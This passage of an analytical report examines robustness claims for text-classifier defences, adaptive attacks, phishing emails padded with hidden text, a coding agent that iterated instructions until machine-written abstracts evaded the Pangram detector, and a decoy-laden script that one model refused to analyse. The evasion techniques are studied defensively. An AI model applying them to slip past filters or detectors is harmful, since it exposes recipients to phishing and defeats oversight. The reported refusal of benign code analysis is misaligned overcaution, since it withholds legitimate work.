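S-GBT's benefit, if it has one, must therefore come from training the model to be smoother, not from the extra term in the proof.

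#### What the reported 90.7% measures

The paper reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for S-GBT on questions from Yahoo, 23.4 points more than GBM. But this figure comes from an experiment that attacked a CNN with particle swarm optimisation (PSO), which searches for combinations of word swaps. The attack's failure on 90.7% of texts does not prove that no successful swap exists for them.

The figure also covers only texts the model had classified correctly before the attack. The model's clean accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 72.6% for a CNN with ordinary training. It therefore classifies about 57% of all texts correctly under attack (0.633 × 0.907).

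The comparison with GBM is uncertain for a related reason. Every older method in the table has lower accuracy under attack than clean accuracy, which suggests that some or all of those figures may count all texts. The table below shows how much this matters for GBM, whose clean accuracy was 72.8%.

| What GBM's 67.3% counts | GBM, all texts | S-GBT, all texts |
|---|---|---|
| Only texts it first classified correctly, as the paper defines the measure | 49% | 57% |
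| All texts | 67% | 57% |

In the first case, S-GBT's advantage shrinks from 23 points to 8. In the second, GBM is better by 10 points. Results on film reviews have the same problem, although the BiLSTM's clean accuracy there was 88.4% with S-GBT, close to the 89.1% it had without a defence.

The proofs for S-GBT cover only BiLSTMs and CNNs, so they don't apply to current language models. They also cover different edits from those used in the tests. The proofs allow any or all of the words to be replaced, but each only with one of its eight nearest neighbours in a fixed set of word vectors. PSO and the other two attacks take their synonyms from different sources.

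| Guarantee | Changes the attacker may make | Changes it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Random masking, with 10 of 50 words visible and a vote share above 0.863 | Replace any two words with anything | Altering a third word, or adding or deleting words |
| Interval bound propagation for synonyms | Replace every word with a substitute from its list | Words outside the lists, or adding or deleting words |
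| S-GBT | Replace every word with one of its eight nearest neighbours | Words outside the lists, or adding or deleting words |

### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Defences need such tests because an attack built for an unprotected model often has incidental properties that the attacker could easily change. TextFooler, for example, stops as soon as the label flips, so the wrong label leads by only a small margin. RTD-Guard benefits because hiding a few words is then often enough to flip the label back.

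An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could keep searching for a text that was still misclassified after masking. ELECTRA is free to download, so the attacker could predict which five tokens the detector would mask. Each candidate text would need two queries to the classifier instead of one. The attacker could also reject any substitute that ELECTRA flagged. Zhu and colleagues tested neither approach, so their detection rates of 96% to 100% apply to attackers who don't know about the detector or don't respond to it.

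The other defences faced attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

| Defence | What the attacker could use in the tests | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against suffixes | Gradients from the trained model, and new positions for the tokens | Largely |
| ATINTER | Scores from the classifier behind the rewriter | Only partly |
| RTD-Guard | Scores from the unprotected classifier | No |
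| Confidence rules in cascades | The cheap models and the decision modules, in the strongest setting | Yes |
| S-GBT | Scores from the trained classifier | Only partly |

Howe and colleagues provide the most convincing evidence for a defence here because they searched for new attacks on each trained model. Adversarial training adds no separate component, so an attacker with the model's gradients already has most of the information needed to attack it. An adaptive attacker would probably also discover the defence's failure against tokens at the start of a text.

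The attacks could respond to ATINTER's rewriter indirectly. On SST-2, TextFooler needed an average of 137 queries per text with the defence and 95 without it, which suggests that it was searching against the rewriter and classifier together. The researchers did not test attacks aimed at the rewriter itself. They argue that these would be difficult because the attacker never sees the rewriter's scores, but they advise prospective users to check this. An attacker could train a similar rewriter and look for edits that it leaves in place.

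A valid proof holds against adaptive attackers because it covers every permitted edit, however the attacker finds it. An attacker who knows the defence benefits mainly by learning which edits the proof leaves out. For example, a spammer who can't change a filter's decision by replacing two words can add a sentence instead, which none of the three guarantees above covers.

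## What is seen in deployed systems

Reports from deployed products show which attacks people try, whereas laboratory tests cover only the attacks researchers chose to run. Most reports on email come from security firms describing their own products, and none of the email reports below gives a success rate.

### Padded emails

In May 2026, the email security firm Sublime Security described two phishing emails that contained long passages of hidden, harmless text (Bertiger and Wescott, *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*). One was a fake cloud storage warning, padded with text from a real Adidas newsletter in a font size of zero. The other posed as a health insurance message and included a passage copied from a romance novel, in almost the same colour as the background. A filter that reads an email's source code still receives the hidden text.

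The hidden text only added harmless words to a phishing message. It gave the filter no instructions, so it is closer to a perturbation than to indirect prompt injection, which is what Bertiger and Wescott call it.

Padding an email with hidden text lowers its score in a simple filter that measures the share of suspicious words. If 6 of an email's 40 visible words are suspicious, the share is 15%. Adding 400 harmless hidden words lowers it to 1.4%. A language model doesn't count words like this, but padding could still reduce the weight it gives to the visible message.

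Sublime's system flagged both emails, partly from signals that padding doesn't affect, such as suspicious links and a first-time sender. Bertiger and Wescott write that whether padding can work depends on how rich the hidden text is and how weak the other warning signs are. Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", although he could imagine a case where it would. He had seen a few dozen unique examples that week. This is good evidence that attackers keep trying, but we can infer almost nothing about how often they succeed from two caught emails.

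Another vendor, Barracuda, reports a much larger count. Its *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes more than a million phishing emails with hidden text between April and July, all promising things like gift cards or expiring reward points. Barracuda counted emails it had detected and doesn't report how many got through. The headline of an AI-generated summary in the OECD's online incident monitor, *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), presents these detections as successful evasions. The emails also belong to one themed campaign, so they may come from only a few attackers.

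Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, distinguishes hidden paragraphs from smaller edits. In the smaller edits, some attackers put random characters inside or between important words, or invisible characters between the letters of a brand name. These edits are the closest real-world match to the character edits in laboratory attacks, because the reader sees a normal word while the tokenizer receives fragments. Cisco Talos claims that random characters make email campaigns significantly more successful, but gives no figure and elsewhere calls the effect of hidden text on email defences "underexplored".

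Cisco Talos gives one example of hidden text changing the output of a deployed system. Hidden French words in an English phishing email confused Microsoft's language detection. A wrong language label could help an email avoid filters that depend on the label, but Cisco Talos doesn't say whether this email reached an inbox.

The firm also tried a phishing email on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A short hidden addition changed the model's description of the email's intent from "neutral" to "positive", and another changed a request for action into a request to schedule a meeting. The demonstration used one email, with additions made for the purpose, and did not test any filter in use.

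Cisco Talos searched a month of emails that customers had reclassified and found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. If those customers were correcting the filter's mistakes, some of the spam had originally got past it, so the data may include successful attacks. But the search also counted hidden tracking images and layouts for different screen sizes, and it couldn't show that hidden text had caused any of the mistakes.

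Before the classifier reads an email, an operator can remove much of this padding by deleting text the recipient wouldn't see. According to Barracuda, attackers respond by hiding the same text in several ways at once, so that it stays hidden if one method fails.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text are easier to audit because researchers can buy access to them and test them on text whose origin they know. Text that a language model has written and then reworded is still machine-written, so these audits mostly avoid a problem with attacks on sentiment classifiers, where rewording may change the meaning and therefore the correct label.

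Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and one open model on 1,992 passages. The passages covered six genres, including news, restaurant reviews and résumés, and the machine-written ones came from four language models. Pangram almost never mislabelled human or machine-written text, even after the rewriting tool StealthGPT had disguised the machine-written text. OriginalityAI and GPTZero did well on ordinary machine-written text but could miss text disguised by StealthGPT. The audit was independent and fairly large, so it is strong evidence that products differ, but its evidence on disguised text is narrower because it comes from one rewriting tool.

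A more determined attacker did much better against Pangram. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) had a coding agent write instructions for disguising machine-written scientific abstracts. The agent saw the detector's verdict on each result and revised its instructions until the text consistently passed. Pangram detected 96% of ordinary machine-written abstracts and 27% of the disguised ones.

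Pangram's 27% score on machine-written text may understate the share it flagged, because the researchers gave half a point whenever it labelled a text "AI-assisted". If every text it flagged had received that label, it would have flagged 54% of the machine-written texts. Pangram almost never flagged human abstracts. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its scores on machine-written and human text, was 63.5%, which requires a score of about 100% on the human abstracts.

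The two studies can both be right. StealthGPT is a general tool, while the agent searched for instructions that worked against this detector. The studies also used different texts, which may matter a lot. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, language models imitated the style of human authors from five samples, with no feedback from a detector. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Pangram missed 10% of these imitations overall but 25% of the scientific ones. Pangram may therefore be worse at detecting AI-generated scientific writing even when no one has searched for instructions that evade it.

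None of these results measures token-level noise. Rewriting changes the vocabulary and sentence structure of a whole text, so a detector that fails on rewritten text may still handle a few odd tokens. Tech Brew's *AI writing loop eating itself* reports that some people add typos on purpose to avoid detection, but doesn't measure whether this helps. The RAID benchmark, a collection of more than 10 million documents, includes several kinds of edits. WHYY's *Can teachers spot AI writing?* reports that detectors became significantly less accurate on RAID's edited texts, and mentions synonym swaps as one example. This general drop doesn't show how extra spaces, misspellings or look-alike letters would each affect accuracy. An audit would have to apply each of them separately to the same passages.

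Detectors also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram labelled only 34% of its abstracts as written or assisted by AI. Pangram reported detecting 99.5% of the model's output at the time, and the researchers suggest that their abstracts may have differed from Pangram's test texts in length or style. A new version of Pangram in May did much better on the abstracts. Operators therefore can't assume that a drop in the detection rate is caused by an attack.

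Human writing also changes over time. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on text from 2010 and tested it on sentences people had written before modern language models existed. It correctly identified 85.9% of the sentences from 2010 as human, but only 73.4% of those from 2020.

The proposed defence keeps training the detector on the unlabelled texts that users submit. Texts disguised with the same method tend to resemble each other, so the detector can learn to recognise them as a group. In the first test, this raised detection of disguised text to 93.3%. After three rounds of attack and retraining, one version caught 99% of machine-written sentences, compared with 49.2% for a detector retrained only on labelled text from earlier rounds. But its balanced accuracy of 94.4% implies that it also flagged about 10% of human sentences.

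### A script that some models would not analyse

A website script reported in October 2026 was apparently written to look more harmful than it was, the opposite of what a spammer wants. The pseudonymous researcher veritas (2026) describes it in *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?*, having found it while collecting fingerprinting scripts, which identify a visitor's browser by details such as how it draws an image. The script's function names referred to poisons and lethal doses. It also contained invisible characters that spelled out a request for dangerous information and references to events that are politically sensitive in China.

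Function names do not affect how a program runs, so the names make no difference to a visitor's browser. They could affect a language model that reads the code, and veritas concluded that the author had added them to make such models refuse to explain it.

GPT-6 Astra refused to analyse the script, citing risks around biological research, even though veritas had explained that the names were probably decoys. Turning on a setting called Daybreak Blue made no difference. GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, analysed the script when given the same prompt, despite the political references.

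This is one observation of two models behaving differently, and veritas doesn't report repeating any of the requests. Even if each of the three attempts had a 50% chance of refusal, two refusals followed by an answer would happen one time in eight. The refusals might also have come from a separate safety filter rather than from Astra.

We also don't know which decoys mattered. The script includes code that appears to run commands on the computer if someone starts it outside a browser, which may have been a good reason for caution, though one unrelated to biology. Someone could look for the cause by removing the function names, the hidden text and the remaining decoys one at a time, and sending each version to both models many times.

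### Why field reports rarely give success rates

A count of detected attacks doesn't reveal how many succeeded. If a filter detects $D$ attacks and catches a share $c$ of all attacks, the number it misses is

$$D \cdot \frac{1-c}{c}$$

Barracuda's count of detections does not show how many attacks got through. A filter that detected a million attack emails would have missed about 1,000 if it catches 99.9% of attacks, or 250,000 if it catches 80%. Sublime's statement that it had not seen the tactic work is similarly limited, because a successful email may look like ordinary mail to the firm unless a recipient reports it.

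Even a complete list of missed emails wouldn't show that padding was responsible, since some would have got through without it. An email provider could measure the effect of padding by searching all its mail, including delivered messages, for hidden text and rerunning the filter on each phishing email with that text removed. Suppose it finds 10,000 padded phishing emails. If the filter caught 9,700 as sent and catches 9,900 without the padding, the padding helped a net 200 emails through, or 2% of the total. The vendors' reports on padding don't include this comparison.

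Laboratory experiments give clear success rates for attacks, but they often provide the attacker with information that a real attacker may not have.

| Attack | Feedback from the target | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes, as Howe and colleagues ran the search | Gradients | 128 candidate swaps tested at each step |
| TextFooler on full film reviews | Probabilities | About 1,100 queries per text |
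| Character edits against Jev | Probabilities | Median of 578 queries per success |
| Rewriting instructions against Pangram | Verdicts on trial texts | Several rounds of revision, then reuse on new texts |
| Padded phishing emails | Perhaps whether a test email arrived | Unknown |

How realistic an attack is depends partly on the product. Anyone with an account can submit texts to a commercial detector and read the verdicts, so a customer could copy the search against Pangram. A company that routes messages with Jev does not have to show its probabilities to the people who write in. A spammer could open an account behind an email filter and check which test messages arrive, but each email gives only one label, and the provider may block a sender who tries hundreds of variations.

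Deployed filters also combine the text with other evidence. An edit that changes a text classifier's output in the laboratory, as the inserted words did in the spam experiments, might not change a filter's decision about an email with a suspicious link from an unknown sender.

A spammer may not need to search for padding that gets past a filter. Barracuda points out that language models can write different padding for every email at almost no cost. If 0.1% of a million varied emails get through, a thousand reach their targets, even if the spammer doesn't know why those ones worked.

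Passing standard tests is weak evidence that a product would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. Pangram held up against StealthGPT but failed against instructions written using its verdicts as feedback. Similarly, standard attacks hardly changed the scores from Alibaba's grading service, but an adapted attack did.
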